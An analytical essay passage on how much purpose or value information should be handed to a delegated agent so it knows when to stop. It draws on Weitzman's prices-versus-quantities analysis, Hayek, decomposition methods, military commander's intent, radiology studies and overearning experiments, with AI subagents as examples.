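Van der Henst, Carles and Sperber tested how well strangers adjust to an asker's purpose in *Truthfulness and Relevance in Telling The Time* (2002). They had experimenters ask people in France for the time and estimated how many rounded it to a multiple of five minutes, allowing for the one in five exact times that are already multiples of five.

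| What the experimenter did | Estimated share who rounded |
|---|---|
| Only asked for the time | 94 percent |
| Held up a watch and said it was going wrong | 49 percent |
| Mentioned an appointment 16 to 30 minutes away | 97 percent |
| Mentioned an appointment less than 15 minutes away | 75 percent |

Everyone in the table had an analogue watch, so some may have rounded because it was easier than reading the exact minute. But in a separate experiment, 57 percent of science students with digital watches rounded too, although they could have read out the digits. Van der Henst and colleagues conclude that people round partly to spare the listener effort, and give the exact minute when they think the listener could use it.

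The appointment result is the most impressive, because the experimenter never said that the exact time mattered, yet some people seem to have worked out within seconds that it did. The effect was modest, though, and being exact took little more than a glance at a watch, whereas an agent that guesses that the manager needs a complete list may have to work for weeks.

The people who were not told a purpose also chose sensibly. Appointments, lectures and television programmes usually start on the hour or half hour, so a rounded time suits nearly everyone who asks. Van der Henst and colleagues name trains as the one regular exception. Someone running for the 3:09 train at 3:08 who hears that it is "ten past three" may give up with a minute left.

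The recall example is like the train example. Most people who ask for a list of suppliers want to buy something, so an agent that assumes this will usually be right. When it is wrong, it can't tell from the words "list the firms that supply part P", and these are the cases where a mistake does the most harm. The third premise is therefore false for many everyday requests, where the setting or habit reveals the purpose, but true for unusual purposes that look like common ones.

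### Acting on the guess

An agent that knows roughly how common each purpose is can use that to decide how thoroughly to search. Suppose 2 percent of requests for supplier lists come from recalls. A thorough search costs 5,000 dollars more than a quick one, and a quick search in a recall misses a supplier and loses the company a million dollars. The expected loss from searching quickly is then 20,000 dollars, which is more than the 5,000 dollars saved, so the agent should search thoroughly every time.

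A manager's silence about a recall is also evidence that there isn't one. If people expect one another to say as much as the purpose requires, a manager with an unusual purpose should mention it. Suppose managers mention a recall nine times out of ten when there is one. Then only about 0.2 percent of the requests that don't mention a recall are prompted by one. The expected loss from a quick search falls to about 2,000 dollars, so the agent should now search quickly.

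| Chance that the list is for a recall | Expected loss from a quick search | Extra cost of a thorough search | Better choice | Average saving from knowing the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 20,000 dollars | 5,000 dollars | thorough | 4,900 dollars |
| 0.2 percent | 2,000 dollars | 5,000 dollars | quick | 1,990 dollars |
| 0.01 percent | 100 dollars | 5,000 dollars | quick | 99.50 dollars |

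An agent that knew the purpose would search thoroughly only in a recall. If the chance of a recall is 2 percent, this would cost an average of 100 dollars per request instead of 5,000, saving the 4,900 dollars shown in the last column. That saving is the value of knowing the purpose, using the earlier definition of value of information.

The fourth step, that an agent with only the instruction cannot tell where to stop except by luck, is therefore too strong. The agent can find the best policy given what it knows, but that policy is a compromise and may be far from the stopping point that suits the manager's actual purpose. At 2 percent, the agent wastes 5,000 dollars on 98 of every 100 requests. At 0.2 percent, it wastes nothing on ordinary requests but fails every manager who didn't mention her recall. A manager may well leave it out, because after a morning of phone calls about defective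 parts, it will seem too obvious to mention.

The agent also needs a basis for estimating the 2 percent. A purchasing clerk with ten years at the company could make a fair estimate. A new clerk couldn't, and neither could a subagent that has seen only its brief. A language model may know a lot about why companies ask for lists of suppliers, but not that this company's part P started catching fire on Tuesday.

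Asking the manager is often better than guessing. At 2 percent, a question is worthwhile if the trouble it causes her is worth less than 4,900 dollars, which is true of nearly any question. At 0.01 percent, it may not be worth calling her out of a meeting. She doesn't have to give her reasons, since her answer to "do you need every one of them?" would distinguish the recall from the other cases.

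### What the rationale leaves out

Suppose the manager explains the purpose: "List the firms that supply part P, because we want to know whether a second supplier exists." The agent now knows that one new name is enough, but it may still go wrong.

The agent may not know how its work affects her. If each enquiry uses up a favour from a friendly customer, she might want the agent to give up after three. It may also not know how the rest of the work is going. If one agent is searching in Europe and another in Asia, and the second found a supplier an hour ago, the first should stop, but it can't learn this from the rationale. Zilberstein's diagnosis module similarly needed information about the treatment module.

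The harm from an error can also vary when the stated reason stays the same. "Because we have to recall it" is true whether the paint on the part smells unpleasant or the part catches fire. The company might stop looking for a twentieth supplier after a day in the first case and spend months looking in the second.

These examples refute the fifth step if it means that a rationale is all an agent needs. The rationale still differs from the other information because it determines what that information implies. Suppose the agent in Europe has no rationale but learns that the agent in Asia has found a supplier. This is a reason to stop if the manager needs only one new name, but a reason to keep going if she is planning a recall, since it shows that there are suppliers she didn't know about.

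### How far up the chain to look

A rationale may itself describe a subgoal. An agent told to "List the firms that supply part P, because we want to compare their prices" may still not know how many prices the manager wants to compare. In the earlier price search, that depended on whether she was buying one unit or fifty, so the agent also has to know about the order. The order serves a production plan, the plan serves the company's profits, and the owners want the profits for something else. If an agent had to understand the whole chain before it could decide when to stop, nobody could brief it, and the manager herself might not know enough to stop.

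Grice's discussion of the car suggests that people can often manage with much less. He points out that people working together need to share only an immediate aim. Two people may both want to get a car going even though each plans to drive off in it and leave the other stranded. They can pass each other screws without knowing this. But they may need to consider the drive ahead to agree on when the repair is finished. A split hose wrapped in tape may be good enough for ten miles to the next village but not for five hundred miles across a desert.

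The agent arguably needs to know the purposes behind its instruction up to the level where someone compares the competing uses of its effort. Suppose the purchasing manager has ten hours of the agent's time to divide between looking for a cheaper source of P and checking an old contract for overcharges. After four hours of searching, another hour would save about $300, while an hour on the contract would save about $500, so the agent should switch to the contract.

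The company might use the savings to raise wages or to build a factory, but the agent doesn't need to know which. Let *k* be the worth of each dollar saved to whatever purpose lies above the department. The two uses of the hour are then worth 300*k* and 500*k*, and for any positive *k*,

$$500k > 300k$$

The higher purpose multiplies the value of the search and the value of the contract by the same number, so it can't change which is larger. But the agent does need to know about the department's savings, because they are the basis for comparing the search with the contract. If it knew only that the list was for comparing prices, it would have no reason to stop searching while prices were still falling.

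If another department could also use the hour, for example to plan a recall, *k* matters again, because someone has to weigh a dollar saved against an injury prevented. That person sits above the purchasing manager, and the agent needs to know what they are weighing. For a subagent, the orchestrator often makes this comparison, since it divides a limited budget among several subagents. If the money left over would go back to a user who has other plans for it, the user makes the comparison.

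This answer works only if everything above that level affects the competing uses in the same proportion. Suppose the owners are secretly selling the company to a buyer who will cancel all its old contracts but keep using part P. An hour on the contract is now worth nothing, while an hour on the search is still worth 300 dollars. The agent can't see this from inside the purchasing department. The manager can correct the figures if she knows about the sale, but otherwise she will send the agent to the wrong job.

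Higher purposes can also lapse, as when the engineers redesign the product and nobody needs P any more. Then *k* is zero, and both sides of a comparison that depended on the product are worth nothing. The agent can handle this without following the engineers' work if someone tells it when the plans change. That takes much less explaining than the whole chain of reasons, although people do forget to pass on such news.

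The answer is defensible under these conditions. Considering the company's highest purpose would add little, because its wish to prosper is compatible with a list of one firm or of twenty. Considering only the instruction's immediate purpose is sometimes enough, but not always, as the rationale about comparing prices shows.

### The thesis that survives

A bare instruction leaves the stopping point open when it could plausibly serve several purposes that call for very different amounts of work, and neither the setting nor a decision by the person who gave it narrows them down. The agent can still act sensibly on a guess, but it has to compromise between the possible purposes. That compromise does the most harm when an uncommon purpose has high stakes and looks like a common one.

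A rationale removes this uncertainty if it reaches the level where someone weighs the agent's effort against other uses of that effort. The agent also needs to know what resources its work uses, what others have already found, and how bad a mistake would be. Without the rationale, it can find the stopping point from those facts only if someone who knows the purpose has already turned that purpose into something the agent can apply, such as a price or a threshold.

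## What can be handed down in place of the reason

A price is the most promising substitute for a reason, because people respond to prices every day without knowing what caused them. The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, gives the example of tin. If a mine closes or someone finds a profitable new use for tin, the metal becomes scarcer and its price rises. A company that makes tin cans then looks for ways to use less of it, without needing to know which event happened or where. Hayek thinks it "very significant" that the cause doesn't matter.

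An agent looking for a supplier of part P seems to be in the same position as the can maker. If the manager tells it that every dollar off the unit price is worth 50 dollars to her, it can calculate that it should accept any price of 102.80 dollars or less. An agent that knew she was buying fifty units would reach the same figure, but this one doesn't have to know about the order. Hayek's example is therefore the best reply to the thesis. Perhaps an agent only needs to know how much its result is worth, not why.

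Hayek also explains why the manager shouldn't decide for herself when the search should end. Much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places, such as which machine is idle or which ship is sailing half empty, and a central office can't collect it all. He would leave decisions to the "man on the spot", who has this knowledge but can't see the rest of the economy. Prices give him the information he lacks. In the supplier search, the agent finds out how much effort a quote takes, while the manager knows how much a saving is worth. If the manager gives the agent a price, it can use both facts without her having to explain her plans.

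However, thousands of buyers and sellers set the price of tin, while there is no market for cheaper quotes on this manager's order, so she has to work out the 50 dollars herself from the size of the order. Hayek writes that such an index "cannot be derived from any property possessed by that particular thing", because it reflects the thing's importance in the whole structure of means and ends. So the agent can do without the purpose only because the manager has already used it to set the figure. Her figure also stays the same until she corrects it, while the price of tin changes with conditions, and Hayek concedes that prices work less well as they become more rigid.

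### Five versions of one instruction

Take the earlier case in which the manager is buying fifty units, prices are spread evenly between 100 and 200 dollars, and each quote takes 2 dollars' worth of effort. She could write any of the following:

- A threshold: "Find a firm that will sell us P for 102.80 dollars or less."
- A price: "Find us a cheap supplier of P. Every dollar off the unit price is worth 50 dollars to us."
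- A budget: "Find us the cheapest supplier of P you can with 100 dollars' worth of effort."
- A stopping rule: "Accept 102.80 dollars or less, or 105 or less if a quote takes more than 5 dollars' worth of effort. Stop if the purchasing system shows that we have cancelled the order."
- A rationale: "Find us a cheap supplier of P, because we need fifty for the pumps we are building this spring."

Suppose quotes turn out to cost 20 dollars each instead of the expected 2. Or suppose they cost 2 dollars, but the company cancels the order just as the search begins. The table shows the expected total cost in dollars, including the search, for an agent that understands the market and follows its instruction sensibly.

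| Instruction | No surprise | Quotes cost 20 dollars | Company cancels the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 5,141 | about 5,780 | 71 |
| Price | 5,141 | 5,447 | 71 |
| Budget | 5,198 | 5,933 | 100 |
| Stopping rule | 5,141 | 5,525 | 0 |
| Rationale | 5,141 | 5,447 | 0 if the agent hears about it, otherwise 71 |

When quotes cost 20 dollars each, the best response is to get fewer of them (about 11) but spend more on them in total, about 224 dollars instead of 71. The agent with the price and the agent with the rationale can both work this out. The agent with the threshold still asks for about 35 quotes, putting in some 700 dollars' worth of effort to reach a price that no longer justifies it. The fixed instruction "get 49 quotes and take the lowest" does even worse, leading to a total of 6,080 dollars. The agent with the budget stops too early, after five quotes. The manager who wrote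 the stopping rule expected that quotes might cost more, but not this much more, so she loses about 80 dollars.

If the company cancels the order, the price is no more useful to the agent than the threshold. If demand for tin collapsed, its price would fall and the can maker would notice. But the manager's 50 dollars falls to zero only if she remembers to tell the agent, and she could just as easily tell it to stop. The agent wouldn't learn of the cancellation from a rationale either, but a rationale would help it recognise the news when it comes. If a supplier mentions hearing that the company has given up making pumps, an agent that knows only the 50-dollar figure has no reason to connect pumps with P, while one that knows what P is for can ask the manager whether to continue.

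The same differences apply to other tasks:

| What the manager hands down | What it carries of the purpose | What she must know to set it | What makes it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold or quantity | The point where she expects improvement to stop being worthwhile | The value of the result, the cost of effort and what is available | A change in any of these |
| Price per unit of result | The value of a little more | The value of the result | A change in that value, or a value that varies from unit to unit |
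| Budget | The most effort she thinks the task deserves | The same as for a threshold, and what else the effort could do | Work that turns out harder or easier than she expected |
| Stopping rule | Her decisions about the cases she lists | The same as for a threshold, in every case | A case she left out |
| Rationale | What the result is for | Why she wants it | A change of plan that nobody passes on, or an agent that misjudges the value |

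A rationale is the easiest for the manager to write because she already knows why she wants the result, but it leaves the agent the most to work out. An agent that can't get from fifty pumps to a price of 50 dollars is better off being given the price, and one that also can't do the search calculation is better off being given the threshold. Stopping rules are popular because they spare the agent this work. Anthropic, for example, writes rules about effort into the instructions for its research system.

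### When to name a price and when to name an amount

Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) compares two of these instructions mathematically. In the paper, the centre of an organisation wants a producer to supply the right amount of something, such as clean air. The centre can order a certain amount, or announce a price and let the producer supply as much as is profitable. If the centre knew all the costs and benefits, it could get the same result either way. The choice matters because the centre has to give the instruction before it knows exactly what the work will cost.

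Let *q* be the amount, *B*(*q*) its benefit to the organisation and *C*(*q*) the cost of producing it. Near the amount that the centre would order, Weitzman approximates both with quadratic curves, and he derives the advantage of naming a price:

$$\Delta = \frac{\sigma^2\,(B'' + C'')}{2\,(C'')^2}$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- Δ is how much better off the organisation can expect to be if the centre names a price instead of an amount. If Δ is negative, the amount is better.
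- *B*″ is the change in the value of one more unit as the amount grows. It is negative, because each unit is worth less than the one before.
- *C*″ is the change in the cost of one more unit as the amount grows. It is positive, because each unit costs more than the one before.
- σ² is the variance of the cost of one more unit, which measures how far the centre's estimate of that cost is likely to be off.

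A price is therefore better when the cost of another unit rises faster than its value falls. A larger σ² makes the choice matter more but never changes which option is better. Weitzman (2019) finds in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* that the same test works for several governments that affect one another's pollution and act strategically, provided their uncertainties are independent.

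Suppose an agent is checking old invoices for overcharges. The manager expects the hundredth invoice to recover 10 dollars and to take 10 dollars' worth of effort. Each further invoice takes 10 cents more effort than the last, because the agent does the easy ones first, and recovers 2 cents less. Her estimate of the effort per invoice is equally likely to be 4 dollars too high or 4 dollars too low. So *C*″ is 0.10, *B*″ is −0.02 and σ² is 16, which gives

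$$\Delta = \frac{16\,(-0.02 + 0.10)}{2 \times 0.10^2} = 64$$

If she says "check 100 invoices", the agent checks 100 however hard the work is. If she says "each invoice is worth 10 dollars", it checks 60 when the work is hard and 140 when it is easy. When the work is hard, skipping 40 invoices misses 416 dollars in overcharges but saves 480 dollars' worth of effort. When it is easy, checking 40 more recovers 384 dollars and takes 320 dollars' worth of effort. In both cases the company gains 64 dollars compared with checking 100, so telling the agent what each invoice is worth is the better instruction.

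Suppose the agent is instead testing parts for an assembly line that needs 100 of them on Monday. The effort is the same as before, but each additional part is worth 50 cents less than the one before it, because a shortage leaves workers idle and extra parts go on a shelf. With *B*″ at −0.50, Δ is −320 dollars, so the manager should ask for 100 parts rather than set a price. An agent that followed a price would test only 60 parts when the work was hard, losing 800 dollars of production to save 480 dollars' worth of effort. When the work was easy, it would test 140, and the company would get nothing for the additional 320 dollars' worth of effort.

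Weitzman's own examples are similar. A factory that runs short of a specialised ball bearing loses far more than the bearings are worth, because machines and materials further along the line stand idle. In an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights, he would order the flights even though this is inefficient, because offering a price might bring too few planes.

The formula does not cover the recall, because the value of another name rises towards the end of the list instead of falling. An amount is still the safer instruction. If the manager sets a price per name slightly too low, the agent may stop at seventeen suppliers. With "Find every firm", the agent at least knows that seventeen is not enough.

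### How well the comparison fits delegated work

Weitzman's central assumption, that whoever does the work learns its true cost only after receiving the instruction, fits delegation well. A manager rarely knows in advance how many calls it will take to reach a supplier. Weitzman also assumes that whoever gives the instruction can't change it for a while. This is true for a subagent that works alone until it returns its answer, but not for one that the orchestrator can interrupt.

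The manager may be unsure about benefits as well as costs. Uncertainty about benefits doesn't appear in the formula, because it does the same harm whether the manager names a price or an amount. But this holds only if benefits are unrelated to costs. During a shortage of P, suppliers are harder to reach and a new one is worth more. An agent working to a fixed price would cut back its search just when the manager most needed it to continue. Weitzman shows that a positive correlation of this kind favours naming an amount.

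His producers follow prices because they keep the profit. An agent doesn't receive the 50 dollars, so the price works only if the agent treats the manager's gain as its own goal. Developers have to test whether language models do this with the budgets and prices they are given. There is some reason to doubt it, because models gave hardly any more reasoning to problems worth more points in the mathematics exams that Fan and colleagues set. The manager must also be able to measure the result. Weitzman notes that a price is at a disadvantage when it is cheap to check whether work meets a standard but expensive to measure by how much. A manager can easily count suppliers, but measuring how thoroughly an agent has checked each one is much harder.

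Prices look better when many agents share a task. Suppose ten agents test the 100 parts, their combined costs match the single agent's, and each agent's costs vary independently of the others'. By Weitzman's formula for several producers, a price then beats a quota of ten parts each by 40 dollars. The agents that find the work easy do more of it, and their mistakes partly cancel out, so the total typically misses 100 by about 13 parts instead of 40. But subagents are often copies of one model using the same tools, so a slow database would delay all of them. If their costs rise and fall together, the price is again 320 dollars worse than the quota.

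Companies seldom rely on prices internally. In 1974, Weitzman called this "a rather startling contradiction" of the claim that prices are generally superior, and noted that Ford and General Motors had tried limited internal pricing schemes and abandoned them. He admitted that a company may exist precisely because its parts affect one another in ways that prices handle badly, but that is also a common reason for having an orchestrator.

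### Finding the price by trial and error

Sometimes the person in charge doesn't know the right price either, because the value of each part of the work depends on the other parts. The economists Fred Taylor and Oskar Lange faced this problem when they argued that a socialist economy could plan its production rationally. Hayek thought planners would find it very difficult to discover the right prices. *Systems Analysis by Multilevel Methods* (Dirickx and Jennergren, 1979) describes Taylor and Lange's proposal that a planning board announce prices, watch for surpluses and shortages, and adjust the prices in response.

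A more exact method comes from Dantzig and Wolfe (1960), in *Decomposition Principle for Linear Programs*. It applies to a company whose divisions share scarce resources, and whose profits and use of resources are proportional to how much it does of each activity. The procedure has four steps:

1. Headquarters announces a price for each shared resource.
2. Each division works out the plan that is most profitable for it at those prices and sends it to headquarters.
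3. Headquarters finds the best mix of all the plans it has received, old and new, that the shared resources allow.
4. This mix implies new prices, and the process repeats until no division can propose anything that would improve the mix.

The process always ends. Headquarters never has to learn how a division works, and no division learns what the others are doing or why a resource is expensive. An orchestrator could similarly ask each subagent what it would deliver at a given price and then revise the price.

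Even the right price may not lead a division to the best plan. In an example from Dirickx and Jennergren, two divisions share 40 units of a resource. In the best plan, the first division uses 15 units and the second uses 25, and the right price is one third of a dollar per unit, if profits are in dollars. But at that price, the first division earns the same profit from plans that use 10, 15 or 22 units. If it picks 10, the company earns 35 dollars instead of 36.67. If it picks 22, the divisions need 47 units and have only 40. With a quota of 15 units, the first division would have used the right amount. This agrees with Weitzman's formula, in which prices perform very badly when the cost of another unit hardly rises.

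Baumol and Fabian (1964), in *Decomposition, Pricing for Decentralization and External Economies*, show that in many cases no prices will lead independent divisions to the plan that is best for the company. Maiti and Sengupta (1973) dispute a related claim, that the company's best plan is generally not the best for each division. In the example above, the company's best plan is indeed one of the first division's best plans. But the division has other plans that are equally good for it, and at the given price it has no reason to choose the one that is best for the company. Dantzig and Wolfe's method avoids this because headquarters uses prices to collect proposals, then chooses the final mix itself and tells each division what to do.

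Prices can also fail when a task can't be divided. Suppose a recall list takes 20 hours and is worth 1,000 dollars, an invoice check takes 5 hours and is worth 200, and each is useless unless finished. With ten hours available, the agent should check the invoices. But no hourly price would lead it to do only the invoice check. Below 40 dollars an hour both jobs are worthwhile, between 40 and 50 only the recall list is, and above 50 neither is. The paper *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* describes the general case, in which pricing a limited resource doesn't always lead to a solution, but any solution it does lead to is a true one. Here, it would have been enough to give the agent a ten-hour budget and the value of each job.

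Exchanging prices and proposals also takes effort, so someone has to decide when to stop. After each round, Dantzig and Wolfe's method can usually give a limit on how much better the best plan could be. In a cost-cutting example by Dirickx and Jennergren, the true minimum cost is 60. After one round, the plan costs 70, and headquarters can already tell that no plan costs less than about 58.9. Dirickx and Jennergren suggest stopping when the gap between the plan's cost and that lower limit is smaller than a tolerance someone has chosen in advance. Choosing a sensible tolerance requires knowing whether a possible saving of about 11 is worth another round, which again depends on what the plan is for.

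### Requirements without values

Aircraft manufacturers pass requirements down a chain, from the whole aircraft to the engine to its pumps and blades. According to *Towards assessing the value of aerospace components*, partners developing a product together often lose sight of its original purpose as the requirements are passed down. Subcontractors then minimise the cost of their own component without considering how a radically new technology might add value to the whole.

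The engineers Paul Collopy and Peter Hollingsworth object to giving component teams requirements without telling them how much exceeding or missing each one would change the product's value. Suppose a fuel pump must weigh no more than 10 kilograms. One team has reached 10 and could save another kilogram for 2,000 dollars, but stops because it has met the requirement. Another team is at 10.1 and spends 50,000 dollars to remove the last 100 grams. If each kilogram saved is worth 5,000 dollars over the life of the aircraft, the first team should have continued and the second should have stopped, since removing 100 grams is worth only 500 dollars. In *value-driven design*, the teams would get a formula that scores a design by its value to the whole product, so they could have worked this out themselves.

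Value-driven design is a strong case for handing down prices, because engineers can often calculate what a kilogram or a litre of fuel is worth. But so far they have tried this mainly in pilot studies of satellites, rockets and aircraft. The values also change. *Value-driven MBSE for evolving business contexts* (2025) warns that shifts in environmental, social and business conditions change which designs are most valuable, which can cause mistakes and rework. It presents a software tool for keeping a design consistent with the current values, and demonstrates it on aircraft electrification.

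A formula also covers only the qualities someone has put into it. If it scores only weight and fuel, a pump design that makes the cabin much quieter gets no extra points. Passenger comfort is one reason for new aircraft programmes, so a pump team that knew this might have told the manufacturer about the quieter design.

### Cases nobody foresaw

The agent looking for a supplier of P may make similar discoveries. Suppose a firm offers the part for 101 dollars but can't deliver before autumn. The agent with the threshold should accept, because 101 is below 102.80, and so should the agent with the price. Only the agent that knows the parts are for pumps the company is building this spring can see that the offer is useless. Or suppose a salesman mentions a different part that fits the same pumps and costs half as much. No instruction about the price of P assigns any value to this information,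 but an agent with the rationale has a reason to tell the manager.

The manager could have included a delivery date and a sentence about substitutes if she had thought of them. In Weitzman's view, the ideal instruction would be a "contingency message" specifying what to do in every possible situation. He rules it out because it would be expensive to write and hard to understand, and because conditions would change before anyone could finish it. His centre therefore chooses between a single price and a single amount. A manager writing to an agent that understands language can also give her reason. Adding "because we need fifty for the pumps we are building this spring" takes a few seconds, and it lets the agent work out what she would have wanted in many situations she didn't list.

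Weitzman argues that telling each producer about the organisation's benefits wouldn't help, because those benefits usually depend on what all the producers do and each controls only its own output. The same difficulty affects rationales, and the agents searching for suppliers in Europe and Asia face it. An orchestrator that collects both agents' results can set a new price or quota that allows for them. A rationale alone can't allow for them, but the orchestrator can also send the results to each agent along with the purpose.

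The manager may also have good reason to keep her plans secret, for instance if she is preparing an unannounced recall. Giving the agent only a number then reveals less. When she has nothing to hide, she can give both a number and a reason. The agent can use the number in ordinary cases and the reason when something unexpected happens. It can also check one against the other. If she writes "accept 120 dollars or less, because we are buying fifty", an agent that knows the market can see that 120 is the right cutoff for one unit rather than fifty, and can ask her about it before the mistake costs her about 370 dollars.

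## People carrying out orders with and without the reason

Armies often hand down a reason together with the task, because a battle can change faster than commanders can issue new orders. In the US Army, the reason goes into a short statement called the *commander's intent*. Small Wars Journal lists the three parts that the Army's planning manual gave it:

- The *expanded purpose* is the broader aim of the operation and how it relates to what the whole force is doing.
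- The *key tasks* are what the force as a whole must do to reach the end state.
- The *end state* is the situation the commander wants at the end, including the condition of the troops, the enemy, the terrain and the civilians.

The statement's purpose explains why the soldiers are fighting, and its end state tells them when they have finished. According to the 2008 edition of the Army's operations manual, quoted by Armchair General, the statement should be only three to five sentences long so that people can remember it. The Army has since rewritten its manual on command, but commanders still have to provide "purpose and direction", according to the U.S. Army's *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine*.

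The Marine Corps Association's *Commander's Intent* explains that the purpose of an order still guides people when their tasks change. Suppose a company has orders to hold a bridge until noon so that a supply convoy can cross. If the convoy is over by ten, the company can report that it is free for other work. If the convoy is running two hours late, the company should try to stay. A company told only to hold the bridge until noon would waste two hours in the first case and strand the convoy in the second. If the purpose was instead to keep the enemy from using the bridge, the company shouldn't leave just because a convoy has crossed.

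This idea is much older than the American manuals. *Mission Command* (Stewart, 2009) quotes the nineteenth-century Prussian general Helmuth von Moltke, who thought it "absolutely necessary" for subordinates to recognise the object of an order, so that they could pursue it even if they had to depart from the order itself. It also retells the story of a Prussian major who made a tactical error by following his superior's direction. The major said he had learned to treat a superior's order as the king's. Prince Frederick Charles replied that the king had made him a major because he trusted him to know when not to obey.

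### How often the intent gets through

Many orders leave out their purpose. In the early 1990s, the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues examined 35 intent statements that American commanders had written during field exercises. Stewart reports that 34 described the desired outcome but only eight gave any higher-level goals. More than a third of the content was about the plan, which the rest of the order already covered. Klein suspected that higher-level goals were missing partly because the exercises didn't simulate the larger units whose goals the commanders would have passed on. As another explanation, Stewart suggests that soldiers with little freedom in how they carry out a task don't need to know much about its context.

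Shattuck, an American officer who taught at West Point, describes a brigade commander who gave the purpose of a battalion's mission only when asked. The commander had written a long intent statement that was mostly instructions to each unit. When the battalion's commander asked him at a later briefing to clarify the mission, he answered, somewhat frustrated, that if the battalion didn't get this right, another unit would not be able to get through. Shattuck thought this was arguably clearer than the written version. The battalion could also judge from it when to stop, which would be once the other unit was through.

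Shattuck then tested whether subordinates could use their commander's intent when events departed from the plan. Four battalion commanders received an order from a fictional brigade and had a week to write their own orders, including statements of intent. Each battalion had four company commanders, who spent another week preparing orders for their companies. Shattuck's team then gave every company commander two reports of unexpected events. In one, something blocked the company from completing its mission, although it could still help with the battalion's larger aim. In the other, the company had completed its mission fairly easily and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commanders said what they expected each company to do, then judged what the company commanders had decided.

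The battalion commanders accepted 17 of the 32 decisions, or 53 percent, as matching their intent. The researchers discounted six of these. In three, the company commander had misread the situation and reached the right answer by luck. In the other three, the decision differed substantially from what the battalion commander had wanted, but he accepted it because the company commander was "thinking along the right lines". That left 11 matches, or 34 percent of the 32 decisions.

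The company commanders who failed to match their battalion commander generally didn't refer to the intent statement. Some stuck to their assigned mission even when an event elsewhere on the battlefield threatened the purpose behind it. Others disagreed with their battalion commander about what a term such as "delay" meant. The time they had served under the same commander ranged from a week to 21 months and made no clear difference, although 16 people are too few to rule one out.

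Stewart objects that the study used the wrong test. The battalion commanders compared each decision with the one course of action they had in mind, but an intent statement is often supposed to allow several. Some of the 15 rejected decisions may have served the purpose just as well. By the same reasoning, the three decisions "along the right lines" should probably count as successes. So the 34 percent is best read as how often company commanders guessed the course of action their battalion commander had in mind, and they may have acted within the intent a good deal more often.

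This still suggests that a sentence of explanation may not settle what an agent should do, since the researchers had checked that the intent statements contained enough information to deal with both events. Shattuck also points out a difficulty that better writing can't remove. People need the intent statement only when the plan fails, and then they have to apply it to a situation its author probably didn't imagine.

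The report of early success posed a problem similar to deciding when to stop, because the company had done what it was told and had to decide whether anything more was worth doing. But Shattuck measured agreement about the next action, not how long anyone kept working. All 16 company commanders also had an intent statement, so the study can't show how much having one helped.

### Reading scans with and without the patient's history

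Medical researchers have made that kind of comparison many times. A doctor who requests a scan can tell the radiologist about the patient's symptoms and history or send the images alone. In *Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests Read With and Without Clinical Information*, Loy and Irwig (2004) collected 16 articles in which the same people read the same tests twice, once with this information and once without it. Overall, the information made their readings more accurate, and it never made them significantly less accurate. The improvement was smaller in the ten articles that used real clinical information than in the six that used plausible information made up by researchers.

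A later review by Yapp and colleagues had similar results. According to Health Imaging's *What impact do clinical histories have on radiologists' diagnostic performance?*, 15 of its 22 studies found that readers did better with the history, six found no significant change and one found that they did worse. This research responds to a worry that a history biases the reader, since a radiologist who expects to see pneumonia may see it where there is none.

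These are the best-controlled comparisons of people doing the same work with and without background information, but most of the benefit probably isn't evidence for the thesis. Yapp and colleagues attribute it to what the patient's history reveals about the probability of disease before anyone looks at the scan. Suppose a certain shadow is eight times as likely to appear in someone with a disease as in someone without it. If 1 percent of patients have the disease, a patient with the shadow has about a 7 percent chance of having it. If the history places the patient in a group where 20 percent have it, the same shadow raises the chance to about 67 percent. The history gives the radiologist more evidence about the patient, but it doesn't necessarily explain what the doctor will do with the report.

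A request can also contain a clinical question, which is closer to a rationale. Suppose one doctor wants a chest X-ray to check the position of a feeding tube, and another wants one to find out why a patient has been coughing for six months. The radiologist can answer the first doctor once she finds the tip of the tube, though she would mention an obvious tumour. To answer the second, she may need to examine both lungs carefully and compare them with older images.

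Radiologists seem to value being told the question. In the *Survey on the radiology report at Chris Hani Baragwanath Academic Hospital*, 88.4 percent agreed that a request should always include a pertinent question in addition to the history, though 46.2 percent thought they could write a good report without the question. The survey recorded opinions, and the studies in the two reviews measured accuracy. Testing the thesis would require giving two groups of radiologists the same images and the same history, telling only one group what decision depended on the report, and recording how long each group kept looking.

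### More chocolate than anyone could eat

In experiments published as *Overearning* (2013), Christopher Hsee and three colleagues recorded when people stopped working. Each participant sat at a computer listening to pleasant piano music and could press a key to interrupt it with a short, unpleasant noise like the sawing of wood. After enough noises, they earned a chocolate. In a second phase they could eat what they had earned, but they knew from the start that they couldn't take leftovers home, so any chocolate they didn't eat was worth nothing to them.

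Some participants had to listen to 20 noises to earn each chocolate. Chicago Booth Review's *Why You're Working Too Hard* (2013) reports that they earned 10.7 chocolates on average and ate 4.3. They listened to about 214 noises, though about 86 would have earned the chocolates they ate. Other participants needed 120 noises for each chocolate and earned 2.5, which took about 300 noises. The two groups did fairly similar amounts of work, considering that the first earned chocolate six times as fast. Hsee and his colleagues call this "mindless accumulation" and conclude that people tend to work until they feel tired rather than until they have enough.

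The high earners could have predicted quite easily how many chocolates they would want if they had thought about it. The researchers described the procedure to a separate group of people and asked how many chocolates they would need to feel satisfied. The Association for Psychological Science's *High Earnings Can Hamper Happiness* reports that the most popular answer was four. A couple of spares would have been reasonable in case the high earners were hungrier than expected, but six spares are hard to justify.

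In another experiment, participants earned jokes instead and had to read all of them within three minutes, so earning more left less time for each. The best number was 6.6, which allows about 27 seconds per joke. Participants who went straight to work earned 11.3, which left about 16 seconds for each. Those who were first asked how many jokes they wanted earned 6.9 and said afterwards that they were happier.

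The researchers also tested a limit on earnings. Everyone now earned a chocolate for every ten noises, but some participants saw a message after earning 12 chocolates that they couldn't earn any more. They could keep listening to the noise, but they listened to less of it than the others did, which suggests that people weren't pressing the key for fun. The amounts in the last two rows of the table come from Chuniversiteit's *You really shouldn’t spend so much time working*, a blog summary of the research.

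| Condition | Noises per chocolate | Average earned | Average eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low rate of pay | 120 | 2.5 | at most 2.5 |
| High rate of pay | 20 | 10.7 | 4.3 |
| No cap | 10 | about 15 | about 7 |
| Cap at 12 | 10 | about 9 | about 7 |

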